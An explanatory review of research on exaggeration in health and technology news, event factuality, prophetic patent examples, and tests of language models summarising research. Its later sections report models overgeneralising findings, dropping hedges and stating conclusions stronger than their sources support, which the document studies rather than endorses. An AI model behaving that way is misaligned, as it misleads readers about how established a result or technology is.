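None of these comparisons proves that press releases cause exaggeration in the news, because some studies may just be easy to exaggerate. If a paper reports that wine drinkers get more cancer, a press officer and a journalist could independently conclude that wine causes cancer. Randomly assigning which press releases get cautious wording deals with this problem. The two groups of studies should then be alike on average, so any difference in the news beyond chance variation comes from the wording.

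Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran such a trial with nine UK press offices, which sent them 312 press releases shortly before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, using "may" or "might" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a trivial synonym change. Press officers could refuse any suggestion. The researchers coded 2,257 news stories without knowing which group they came from.

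An *intention-to-treat* analysis of the results compares the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not press officers took the advice. An *as-treated* analysis compares press releases by what they contained when they went out. The as-treated analysis is closer to what journalists read, but it no longer compares randomly assigned groups, so other differences between careful and careless press officers may affect the results.

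| News outcome | Intention-to-treat: with and without the suggestion | As-treated: with and without the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% and 52% | 60% and 32% |
| Main claim matches the evidence | 62% and 60% | 67% and 39% |
| Story says whether the study can show cause | 15% and 10% | 20% and under 1% |

The only statistically significant intention-to-treat difference was for headlines, and it came almost entirely from the group that received both suggestions. Headlines matched the evidence 62% of the time in that group, compared with 49% in the group that received only the wording suggestion and 52% in the control group. These results weakly support the idea that cautious wording changes headlines.

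The main problem was that the groups' press releases ended up too similar to produce much difference in the news. Many press officers had already started writing cautiously, and they rejected about 40% of the suggested changes to main claims. In the final press releases, 91% of main claims matched the evidence in the groups that received wording suggestions, compared with 82% in the others.

The as-treated result for caveats is more convincing than its design would suggest, because journalists almost never wrote a caveat unless the press release included one, so they probably copied it. Even when the press release had a caveat, four stories in five left it out. A language model could therefore see a claim in many documents but its caveat in only a few. The trial agrees with the earlier UK studies on coverage, since neither analysis found that caution made journalists less likely to pick up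 a story.

### Which exaggerations concern maturity

Presenting an animal result as a human one is the exaggeration most like overstating a technology's maturity. A drug that shrinks tumours in mice has been demonstrated in mice but is still only proposed as a treatment for people. A headline that announces it as a new cancer treatment overstates its maturity by at least one stage. Sumner and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 10% of non-human research leads to clinical use, so a reader who took every such headline literally would usually be wrong.

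The match with technology news is imperfect, though. Much of this research is about biology, so there may be no treatment to classify as proposed, demonstrated or deployed. One of the coders' examples of a text that seems to be about humans is "a pregnant mother's stress level affects the brain of her unborn baby". The motives also differ. Universities sometimes avoided mentioning animals because they didn't want to draw attention to their animal laboratories. Most of the universities in the sample later committed to being open about animal research, and Bratton and colleagues think this may explain why the rate fell from 36% to 21%. A company announcing a battery has no such reason to be vague, so neither percentage is a good estimate of the rate in technology news.

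Presenting a correlation as a cause is usually a different mistake from misstating how mature a technology is. If a press release wrongly says that wine prevents a disease, the claim is false, but it doesn't misstate the maturity of any technology. The two mistakes overlap when the supposed cause is a technology. Suppose people who use a fitness app lose more weight than people who don't, and the press release says the app causes weight loss. The release then presents the app's effect as demonstrated when the study hasn't shown it.

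Advice is somewhere in between. If a scientist says that hospitals should adopt a screening test, a careless reader could assume that hospitals already use it, even though the scientist didn't say so. Advice is also the least reliable of the three measures.

The coding schemes don't record the error that matters most for products, which is presenting a successful trial as something patients can already get.

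### Detecting exaggeration automatically

Comparing a press release with its paper takes experts several hours, which is too slow for large collections, so computer scientists have tried to automate the work. Wright and Augenstein (2021) turned the Cardiff group's data into a test for software in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*. The test has 663 pairs of sentences, each matching the main conclusion of a paper's abstract with the corresponding sentence from its press release. The labels compare the strength of the two sentences' causal claims on a four-level scale. In 406 pairs the strength is the same, in 144 the press release exaggerates, and in 113 it understates the finding. Studies that count only exaggeration can miss that understatement was almost as common in this data.

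They scored programs with *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines the share of a program's flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages this score over the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A program that always answered "same" would get about 25 out of 100.

Their best program for comparing the two sentences directly scored 47. Rating the strength of each sentence separately and then comparing the ratings worked better, scoring 61 after training on 4,500 labelled sentences. That method had an advantage because the correct labels also came from comparing strengths. The hardest pairs contained a direct causal claim and a hedged one, such as "reduces" and "may reduce". This is a problem for judging a technology's maturity because the same small words often separate a hoped-for effect from one that researchers have shown.

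Classifying the strength of a claim in a single sentence is easier than comparing claims between a paper and its press release. The classifier in *Causal Language in Observational Studies* reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 (89 on the scale above) when it sorted single sentences from abstracts into four levels of claim strength. A comparison requires classifying both claims correctly, and press releases are less uniform than abstracts.

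Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) covered more kinds of change in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*. They paired 800 findings from papers with reports of them in science news or tweets, and asked people with relevant degrees to judge the pairs for causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. The reported finding was more general than the original in 49% of pairs, and the level of certainty changed in 60%, sometimes downwards.

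A claim that is too general or too certain can make a technology seem more mature than it is. If a robot has folded one kind of towel in a laboratory, "robots can fold laundry" is too general, because it implies that the broader use has been demonstrated too. Saying "the battery lasts 20 years" when engineers only think it could is too certain, because it presents a prediction as a result.

People found these judgements difficult. Annotators' agreement on causality, certainty and generality was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models that Wührl and colleagues fine-tuned for the task had macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for causality and certainty. General-purpose models given only instructions and examples did worse, scoring at best 0.46 for causality. The general-purpose models were small ones from 2023, but with labels this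 uncertain, even an excellent model might not score much higher.

Some newer papers still test old models. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) looked for outcome switching, in which a trial report changes which result counts as the main one. To find it, a program has to recognise whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome. A combination of three models scored an F1 of 0.78, while other researchers had reported 0.87 to 0.90 with fine-tuned models on an easier version of the data. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

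Current models do much better on a related task. In Zyskind (2026), *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered questions about whether anyone had already studied a topic, and often claimed that a paper they cited came close to answering the question. Zyskind collected 138 of these claims that were wrong because the paper differed from the question in several important ways. When the same models checked each claim separately, with the full text where it was available, they rejected 120 of the 138 and accepted 230 of 245 correct claims. This task differs from comparing a press release with an abstract, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores. But they suggest that a careful check by a good model now catches most overstatements of this kind.

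The models made those 138 wrong claims themselves, in ordinary answers. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) found a similar gap in 22 earlier models. Favourably worded abstracts of clinical trials misled these models more than they misled human experts, although the models could generally recognise the slanted wording when asked. Evidently, a model can repeat exaggeration even if it is able to detect it.

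Models can also add exaggeration when they write. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that they overgeneralise in summaries, and *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024) found that they can present correlations as causes. Two models did this in about a third of the headlines they wrote. A third, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was close to the 22% rate that an earlier study had found in press releases written by people.

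### News about AI, quantum computing and energy

Outside health, the most useful figures come from the computer science papers in Wührl and colleagues' data. Reports of these papers raised the level of certainty in 43.5% of pairs, compared with about 30% in biology, medicine and psychology. They also strengthened causal claims more often, but overgeneralised less. If this pattern holds more widely, news about computing is especially likely to present possible results as definite, the kind of change most likely to make a technology sound more mature. However, the evidence is thin, because computer science supplied only about a fifth of the pairs and its annotators agreed even less about certainty than those in the other fields.

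Exaggeration in AI can also start in the papers. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that the research community plays a central part in creating AI hype, much as the Cardiff group found for health, but doesn't measure how often this happens. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that could help. It finds the evidence for a claim in the body of a paper and scores how far the claim goes beyond that evidence. The researchers trained it on more than 10,000 claims from two leading AI conferences. Eight language models first rated the claims, and the researchers then adjusted the ratings using peer reviewers' comments and checked them with people.

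An accurate news story about an AI paper can still understate what AI can do. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the models that academic papers most often tested in 2025 were GPT-4o and GPT-4, which were already well behind the best available. Newspapers may have become more careful about AI. According to IO+'s *Journalists are writing in a more nuanced way about AI*, the Dutch researcher Jessy de Cooker studied 50 years of coverage in five newspapers and concluded that it had become more realistic by 2022. But he analysed metaphors, such as "metal losers" for robots, and an article can avoid these and still misreport whether a technology has been proposed, demonstrated or deployed.

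Researchers studying coverage of quantum technology have mostly looked at how writers present it. Meinsma, Rothe and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum in the media*, analysed 385 Dutch newspaper articles and found that these regularly presented the technology as beneficial and as mysterious, and mentioned risks less often. The study didn't check the articles against research papers, so it provides no exaggeration rate to compare with those for health.

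*Can Quantum Physics Help Fight Climate Change?* (Bernstein, Krajewski and Fisher, 2025) comes closest to addressing how mature a technology is, and it also touches on energy. The researchers read 100 press releases, mostly from the first half of 2024, and sorted their content into themes. The main theme was quantum computing as a climate solution. One press release, about a new research centre in California, said quantum computing had "immense potential" to combat climate change, among other things. Only the word "potential" marks this use as proposed, and a short summary can easily drop it.

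Careful readers can make the same mistake. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the promise of quantum technology for the climate could be overstated, yet they cite a partnership between PsiQuantum and Mitsubishi as a tangible example of the technology starting to move from theory to practical use. Their source was a press release announcing that the two companies would work together to design energy-efficient materials, so on that evidence the materials were still only proposed.

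## How texts mark planned and completed work, and the case of patents

One word can determine whether a sentence reports a hope or a result, as "potential" does in that press release about quantum computing. Linguists study such words as part of *event factuality*, which is whether a text presents an event as having happened, as possible, or as not having happened. This is separate from whether the event happened. If a company's press release falsely says that its battery passed a test, it still presents that as a fact, and readers have to look elsewhere to find out that it isn't.

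English has several ways to signal whether an event happened. Tense separates "the robot folded a towel" from "the robot will fold a towel". Modal verbs such as "may" and "could", and hedges such as "potentially", present the event as a possibility. Negation rules it out. Attribution, as in "the company says the robot folded a towel", makes somebody other than the writer responsible for the claim. The verb that introduces an event can also indicate its outcome. "Managed to land the rocket" means that the rocket landed, "failed to land the rocket" means that it did not, and "tried to land the rocket" leaves the outcome open.

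### One sensor at four stages

Suppose a company has an idea for a sensor that listens for leaks in buried water pipes. Four sentences about it could read as follows.

| What the writer reports | Sentence | Words that carry the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | The company plans to build a sensor that finds leaks in buried pipes. | "plans to build" |
| A prediction | The sensor could find most leaks within an hour. | "could" |
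| A demonstration | In a trial on two kilometres of disused pipe, the sensor found nine of ten leaks. | "in a trial", "disused", "found" |
| Routine use | Repair crews use the sensor every night to find leaks. | "repair crews", "use", "every night" |

The plan and the prediction both describe a proposed technology. But if someone shortens the plan to "a sensor that finds leaks", the shortened version describes a sensor that already works.

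Tense and modal verbs do little to separate a sensor's trial from its routine use, because both are reported as real events. A reader has to notice who used the sensor, where, and how often. Research on event factuality is therefore directly relevant to telling *proposed* technology apart from the two later stages, but much less useful for telling *demonstrated* from *deployed*.

"The sensor finds leaks in buried pipes" would fit any of the four situations. An engineer could write it about a drawing, or a salesperson about a product with thousands of users. The simple present tense is ambiguous in this way throughout technical writing, and US patent law makes use of the ambiguity.

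### Collections of labelled events

Researchers need texts in which people have labelled the events to test whether programs can read these signals. Sauri and Pustejovsky (2009) labelled the events in 208 news documents for *FactBank 1.0*. News often reports other people's claims, so FactBank records whose view each label represents. In "the company says the sensor found a leak", the company is certain and the journalist is uncommitted. *Neural models of factuality* (2018), which uses only the writer's view, counts 9,761 events in FactBank. It also describes datasets that replace the labels with a scale from −3 (certainly did not happen) to 3 (certainly did).

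The largest collection comes from Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *MAVEN-FACT*. It has 112,276 events in 4,480 documents and uses five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Invented example | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT+ | Certain | The sensor found the leak. | 105,209 |
| PS+ | Possible | The sensor may have found the leak. | 3,874 |
| PS− | Possibly not | The sensor may not have found the leak. | 540 |
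| CT− | Certainly not | The sensor did not find the leak. | 2,330 |
| Uu | Unknown from the text | They asked whether the sensor had found the leak. | 323 |

The weak point of this scheme for technology is its top label, CT+. In their instructions to language models, Li and colleagues defined it as an event that is certain to happen or to have happened. A model following that definition could give the same label to "the sensor went on sale in May" and "the sensor will go on sale next May", although only the first means that people can already buy the sensor. A good score on this dataset therefore would not prove that a model can tell a confident announcement from a launch.

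The 47 annotators judged each event from the text alone. When two groups labelled the same 100 documents, they agreed on 96.1% of events. But 94% of all events are CT+, so two people who mostly chose that label would agree about 88% of the time by chance. Corrected for chance, agreement was roughly 0.68 out of 1, far better than the 0.2 or so that Wührl and colleagues' annotators reached for certainty in science news. Judging whether one text presents an event as real seems easier than judging whether two texts are equally certain about a finding.

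Readers infer some things that the text doesn't mark. Nothing in the title of *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) denies that he knows better, yet most people conclude that he doesn't. The paper tested BERT, an early and fairly small language model, on seven factuality datasets and found that it failed on inferences of this kind. A similar sentence in technology writing is "the founders believed that the device could run hundreds of tests on a drop of blood".

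### How well models read the signals

Early programs applied hand-written rules to these signals. One was De Facto, which Saurí and Pustejovsky describe in *Assessing the Factuality Degree of Events in Text*. Li and colleagues compared two newer approaches, fine-tuning small models on their labelled events and giving general-purpose language models instructions and five examples. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for the best small model and for the best general-purpose model, GPT-4, with step-by-step rules in its instructions.

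| Label | DMBERT (small, fine-tuned) | GPT-4 (instructions only) |
|---|---|---|
| CT+ | 96.3 | 94.5 |
| PS+ | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| PS− | 30.7 | 21.6 |
| CT− | 60.0 | 42.6 |
| Uu | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| Macro-F1 | 47.6 | 42.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that language models do significantly worse than fine-tuned ones. This is true on average, but GPT-4 did slightly better on possible events, the label closest to *proposed*. It found 59% of them, compared with 38% for the fine-tuned DMBERT, though more of GPT-4's guesses were wrong. A handful of cases can also move the average, because "possibly not" and "unknown" get two-fifths of the weight but make up less than 1% of the events. GPT-4 did poorly when asked which words supported its answers, with an F1 of 19.5, compared with 45.4 for a fine-tuned model.

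In a pilot on 500 events, Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's performance depended heavily on its instructions. When they asked the model to pick one of the five labels, it recognised only 19% of the events that were not plain facts. They then reduced the choice to "fact" or "not a fact", added step-by-step rules, and told the model to choose "not a fact" when in doubt. It now recognised 97% of the non-facts but mislabelled more than four in five of the facts, so the new prompt had mostly replaced a bias towards "fact" with a bias towards "not a fact".

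Li and colleagues also tested whether factuality labels prevent mistakes about what happened. They took documents that mention an event without presenting it as a fact, and had GPT-4 write questions that a reader would get wrong by treating the event as a fact. One document describes a bus bombing and reports claims that the bus company had refused to pay protection money. The question is whether the bombing happened because of that refusal, and the correct answer is no, since the refusal is only a claim. Three experts checked the questions, and 450 remained.

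| Information given with the document | Llama 3 (8B) correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| Label predicted by a small model | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Correct label | 88.9% | 97.8% |

With correct labels, GPT-4's error rate fell from 16.7% to 2.2%. Even with the small model's unreliable labels, errors fell by two-thirds. But the labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the prompts that included them also contained an instruction to separate actual events from possible ones, and the plain prompts did not. The researchers had also designed the questions so that the right answer would be no, and a note that an event may not have happened makes a model more likely to answer no, whether or not it has interpreted the document correctly. A fairer comparison would give the same instruction without labels and include questions whose answer is yes.

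These models are all several generations old, and nobody appears to have published a retest on current ones. Current models would probably do better, given how well they checked claims about earlier research in Zyskind's study. Later work has instead turned to new kinds of text. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) develops labels for political speech. One of the earlier schemes it reviews has a separate category for predictions, which would suit technology better than a label that covers both past events and confident forecasts.

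### Experiments that nobody ran

US patents often describe experiments that never took place. These *prophetic examples* give a method and often the result the inventor expects, while *working examples* report what the inventor did. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) compares the two within a single patent on treating pain with Botox. The working example reports in the past tense that researchers injected rats, recorded how often they lifted or licked a limb, and found less pain at higher doses. A prophetic example describes a fictional 46-year-old woman with arthritis pain in her shoulder. A doctor injects the muscle, and within a week her pain "is substantially alleviated".

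Hypothetical examples in patents can be very detailed. Freilich and Ouellette (2019), in *Science Fiction*, reprint a recipe from a chemistry patent that ends with 1.8 grams of a compound "melting at 183°–184°C". The recipe is in the present tense, which suggests that nobody had made the compound that way when the inventors applied for the patent. In another patent, a 67-year-old man takes a plant extract for three years and his pancreatic tumour shrinks. Freilich notes that real experiments have found the extract extremely toxic.

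US law allows a patent to include experiments that nobody has run, because an inventor does not have to build an invention before patenting it. The application has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, and has to show that the inventor had it fully in mind. For early machines, a drawing usually did both, since an engineer could tell from it how the machine would behave. Drawings were less useful in chemistry, where a diagram of a molecule doesn't show how to make it or what it is good for, so patent lawyers in the early twentieth century began to include written examples instead. They then argued that a chemist could support a patent with an experiment without running it, just as an inventor could patent a machine from a drawing without building it. The analogy is weak, because chemical results are much harder to predict, but the patent office and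 the courts accepted it.

In 1980 a federal court in Delaware complained that the US Patent and Trademark Office was letting applicants mislead it. The office added rules to its examiners' manual the following year. The rules originally barred applicants from giving results in prophetic examples, but the office withdrew most of the rules after nine months. It still allowed prophetic examples and kept the rule that working examples use the past tense and prophetic ones use the present or future.

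An applicant who breaks the tense rule can lose the right to enforce the patent. USPTO's *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021) calls it fraud to write that an experiment "was conducted" when the applicant knows it was not. But the rule does little to help readers who have never heard of it, since "the mixture is stirred for 18 hours" looks like an ordinary instruction.

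### How common prophetic examples are

Freilich used the tense rule to count prophetic examples. Her program split the examples sections of chemistry and biology patents into separate examples, about 12.3 million in all, and classified each by its verbs. A patent agent checked 100 of them and found that the program had classified six prophetic examples as working and three working examples as prophetic. Her counts of prophetic examples are therefore probably a little low.

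| | Granted patents, 1976–2017 | Applications, 2001–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,160,471 | 1,054,087 |
| Documents with an examples section | 559,406 | 463,743 |
| Share of all examples that are prophetic | 17% | 16% |
| Documents with both kinds of example* | 24% | 38% |
| Documents with only prophetic examples* | 6% | 3% |

*As a share of documents with an examples section.

Freilich and Ouellette write that almost a quarter of patents in these fields have at least one prophetic example. But the 24% in the table covers only patents that mix the two kinds of example. Adding the 6% that have only prophetic examples gives 30% of patents with an examples section, or about 14% of all chemistry and biology patents.

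In a random sample of 1,000 prophetic examples, Freilich found that only 1.9% involved people, while 91.4% described laboratory work without animals or living cells. Freilich also found that, of 1,000 examples, 42% gave a method and no result, so a reader could reasonably treat them as recipes. Another 17% gave a general result and 41% a detailed one, usually with numbers. The examples with results can mislead anyone judging maturity, because they supply the kind of evidence that would normally move a technology from *proposed* to *demonstrated*.

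The method works less well for other industries. Patents on machines, electronics and software also describe things that nobody has built, but rarely in a separate examples section. The percentages therefore can't be applied to robots or batteries.

### What happens when scientists cite them

Freilich randomly selected 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and were cited in scientific publications, then read one citing document for each. In 99 cases the citation did not make clear that the work was hypothetical. One article cited a patent as evidence that a reaction "has been carried out". The exception was an article on microneedles, tiny needles for delivering drugs through the skin. Its author wrote that others had proposed the idea in the 1970s but nobody demonstrated it experimentally until the 1990s. He was named as an inventor on 34 patents and applications, so he presumably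 knew the convention for prophetic examples.

Freilich concludes that prophetic examples mislead scientists, but her check supports the slightly narrower claim that the warning disappears when scientists cite them. Some citing authors may have known that an example was hypothetical and not thought it worth mentioning. Another citation that she counts as incorrect lists known routes to a class of chemicals, and a route can be known without anyone having tried the version in the patent. She also had no comparison group of citations to working examples. Still, whatever the citing author knew, later readers can't learn from the article that the example was hypothetical. Freilich adds that databases extract chemical structures from patents automatically, so predictions can lose their context there too.

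Translation can remove the marker too, since Chinese verbs, for example, have no past tense. Patent offices in Europe, Canada, Japan and China are more sceptical of prophetic examples, but companies often file the same text in several countries, and Freilich and Ouellette warn that the distinction may be lost in translation.

### Should the law allow them?

The argument for allowing prophetic examples is that testing takes time and money that inventors often don't have before they need a patent. One pair of inventors found a non-toxic material that releases scent slowly, and wrote seven prophetic recipes to cover different fragrances instead of testing each one. A start-up may need a patent to raise the money for its experiments. Drug companies also want protection before they pay for large trials. The patent on doxercalciferol as an osteoporosis treatment combined real early trials with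 an invented twelve-month trial of 35 people. The company later won approval for the drug and sold millions of doses, so a prophetic example is not a sign that a technology will fail.

Freilich's data weaken this case but don't refute it. Small companies, universities and individual inventors wrote only 13% of the prophetic examples in her data. Few of the examples involved people, which suggests that few applicants use them to get ahead of clinical trials. The odds that an owner would abandon a patent after four years were also about 35% higher if it had twenty more prophetic examples. That could mean the predictions turned out to be wrong, but owners abandon patents for many reasons, and Freilich did not check the predictions.

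Prophetic examples can also block other inventors. One patent described a woman with asthma who improves after inhaling iodide. When other inventors later applied to patent the use of iodide against microbes, the patent office rejected their application, reasoning that the asthma treatment would also have killed microbes in the throat.

Even those who defend prophetic examples have little reason to object to labelling them. Freilich and Ouellette propose a heading such as "hypothetical experiment", or an opening phrase saying that the inventor expects these results. They interviewed 26 professional patent writers, and those who used prophetic examples agreed that labelled ones would protect an invention equally well. Several mentioned that labels would remove one advantage, the chance that investors might mistake predictions for results. Freilich also wants applicants to explain why they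 expect the experiment to work, and to have a grace period to replace predictions with real data. She does not propose a ban, because so many existing patents depend on prophetic examples.

In its 2021 notice, the patent office called labelling or separating prophetic examples a "best practice", but did not require it. An examiner who is unsure whether an example's results are real can reject the claims that depend on it. The applicant can respond with actual test results or with strong reasons to expect the predicted ones. The office has since added this guidance to its examiners' manual, in MPEP's *Working and Prophetic Examples* (2022).

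### An untested risk for language models

Nobody appears to have tested whether language models can tell prophetic examples from working ones. *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?* (2025) tested whether models could decide if an invention was new by comparing a patent claim with earlier documents. Models struggled when an earlier document implied a relevant detail without stating it. The verb tense of a prophetic example also only implies that nobody ran the experiment, so models could struggle there too, though the two tasks are quite different.

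A model reading a patent could mistake a present-tense example for a result, or put the example into the past tense when summarizing it. Many models have probably met the tense rule in training and could explain it if asked, but they may still fail to apply it in an ordinary answer. A model could also pick up the error in training. If the citations Freilich checked are typical, it will have read scientific articles that present predictions as completed work, and the tense rule can't help when an article has already dropped the present tense. Labels in patents would help people who read the patent itself, but that doesn't settle whether a label in training text affects what a model later states.

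AI tools may also write more of these examples. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a study in which researchers asked two patent-drafting systems and ChatGPT-4o to write up four technologies in fluid dynamics, two existing and two hypothetical. None of the tools produced a workable account of the hypothetical ones. They wrote credible but wrong or speculative descriptions without indicating that they had no solution, and the researchers judged that these would often satisfy a patent examiner. Chin argues in *Warranting Words* that such tools will fill patents with detailed but fictitious data, though he doesn't test how often this happens. The tense rule assumes that the drafter knows which experiments the inventor ran, but a drafting tool has that information only if somebody provides it.

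## Tests of models summarising research and rating readiness

The present tense in a patent can mean that nobody ran the experiment, but in a summary of a published study it makes a result sound broader. "The drug reduced pain" reports what happened to some patients, while "the drug reduces pain" sounds like a general fact about the drug. Language models often change the past tense to the present when they summarise research, and researchers have measured how often.

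### Nearly 5,000 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 summarised full articles about clinical studies. The coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

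- *Generics.* These are statements about a whole category with no word such as "some" or "75%", for example "parental warmth is protective".
- *Present tense.* The original says that a treatment worked in the study, and the summary says that it works.
- *Recommendations.* The original reports a finding, and the summary says what doctors or governments should do about it.

A text counted as "generalised" if it had at least one of these kinds of conclusion. Coders agreed well on this, with chance-corrected agreement of at least 0.79.

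The medical abstracts are the better test because only 20 of them were already generalised. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 were, which left models little room to broaden them. The table shows the share of medical abstract summaries that were generalised under three requests. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to work step by step, and one told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

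| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

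Across all models and abstracts, the odds of being generalised were twice as high for summaries as for the originals. The odds ratio was about 9 for ChatGPT-4o and 39 for LLaMA 3.3. Summaries from the three Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not differ significantly from the originals.

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse, but that conclusion depends heavily on two models, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Under the plain request, the four older models (the first four in the table) average 38.5% and the six newer ones 52%. Without those two, the newer average is 39.5%. The differences between companies look more reliable than any trend over time.

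### Which changes affect maturity

The overall figures mostly measure changes in tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted each kind of change separately for the four older models, and the number of newly generalised summaries always equals the number that moved from past to present tense. This follows from the definitions, because generics and most recommendations are also in the present tense.

A change of tense affects how mature a technology sounds, because the present tense can describe a plan, a demonstration or a product equally well. But "the robot folds towels" doesn't mean that anyone uses the robot, so not every change of tense should count as overstating maturity.

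Some of the changes may make a technology sound less mature. The generalised conclusions often contained hedges such as "may" or "suggests". If a trial found that a drug reduced pain and the summary said it "may reduce pain", the coders would record a broader claim, because the summary covers people outside the trial. But a reader judging maturity could take the same sentence to mean that nobody has shown the drug to work yet.

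Recommendations relate more closely to the distinction between *demonstrated* and *deployed*. In one example, researchers reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Calling it an option implies that patients can choose it, which the researchers did not claim.

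The older models rarely turned findings into advice. Under the plain request, they added a recommendation in 19 of 800 summaries and left out one from the original in 30. The newer models have no such breakdown, so it is unclear from the large figures for ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 whether those models did this more often.

### Experts, temperature and a request that backfired

*NEJM Journal Watch* publishes short summaries of medical studies that specialists write for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of 100 articles by these specialists with summaries of the same articles that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a summary being generalised were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the specialists, with a plausible range from 3.06 to 7.70.

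Individual models vary widely around that average. The published coefficients give odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The specialists are also a demanding comparison, since the trials of science news found that university press officers exaggerate far more often. No Claude model took part, although Claude stayed closest to the originals on abstracts.

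*Temperature* controls how random a model's choice of words is, and 0 is the least random setting. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend the lower setting for work where mistakes have serious consequences. However, only 400 of the summaries used temperature 0, and many chat applications don't let people change the temperature.

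Asking models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, and every model tested with that request did worse except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but they did not test this.

Summary length could be a simpler explanation. A summary counts as generalised if it contains even one broad sentence, so if the request for accuracy produced longer summaries, more of them would contain such a sentence. The analysis didn't adjust for length. Someone could check this by measuring the share of conclusions in the existing summaries that are broad, instead of the share of summaries with at least one broad conclusion.

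Comparisons with an abstract also miss any caution the abstract had already lost. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. This is consistent with models removing hedges when researchers use them to polish their writing, but doesn't prove it. The amount of hedging a summary could lose also depends on the field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims. The model rated them weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences.

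### Do newer models still do it?

All ten models are now well out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones. The nearest equivalent, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), uses a different method. It studies systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. "Smoothing" here means stating a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the cited documents justify.

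To measure smoothing, a program first extracts the main conclusions from a report. One language model then searches the cited documents for evidence for each conclusion, and another searches for limits and contradictions. The program groups the evidence by topic, and a final model scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading.

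All seven systems did this regularly. On questions about AI research, about 29% of conclusions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures are probably too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the conclusions the program flagged.

One recurring pattern is to state that techniques will work together when they have only been tested separately. One report stated that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together let very large models respond quickly. Each technique had been demonstrated in particular settings, but the combination was only proposed, because none of the cited documents had tested it.

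This happened partly because the systems rarely read the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on search results for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore had the two models write their reports again, giving them the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both.

| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
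|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

Asking for care helped here but backfired in the 2025 study. The models here are newer, the measure is different, and the instructions were about strength of evidence rather than inaccuracy in general. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the contrast, but the 2025 result is a poor reason to avoid asking a current model for careful wording. The instructions also worked much better when the model was given the evidence.

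Newer models may have more trouble reporting a status than judging it. Zyskind gave six current systems 40 research questions that nobody had answered when the models were trained. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly for only 8%, and usually described related work as having mostly answered the question.

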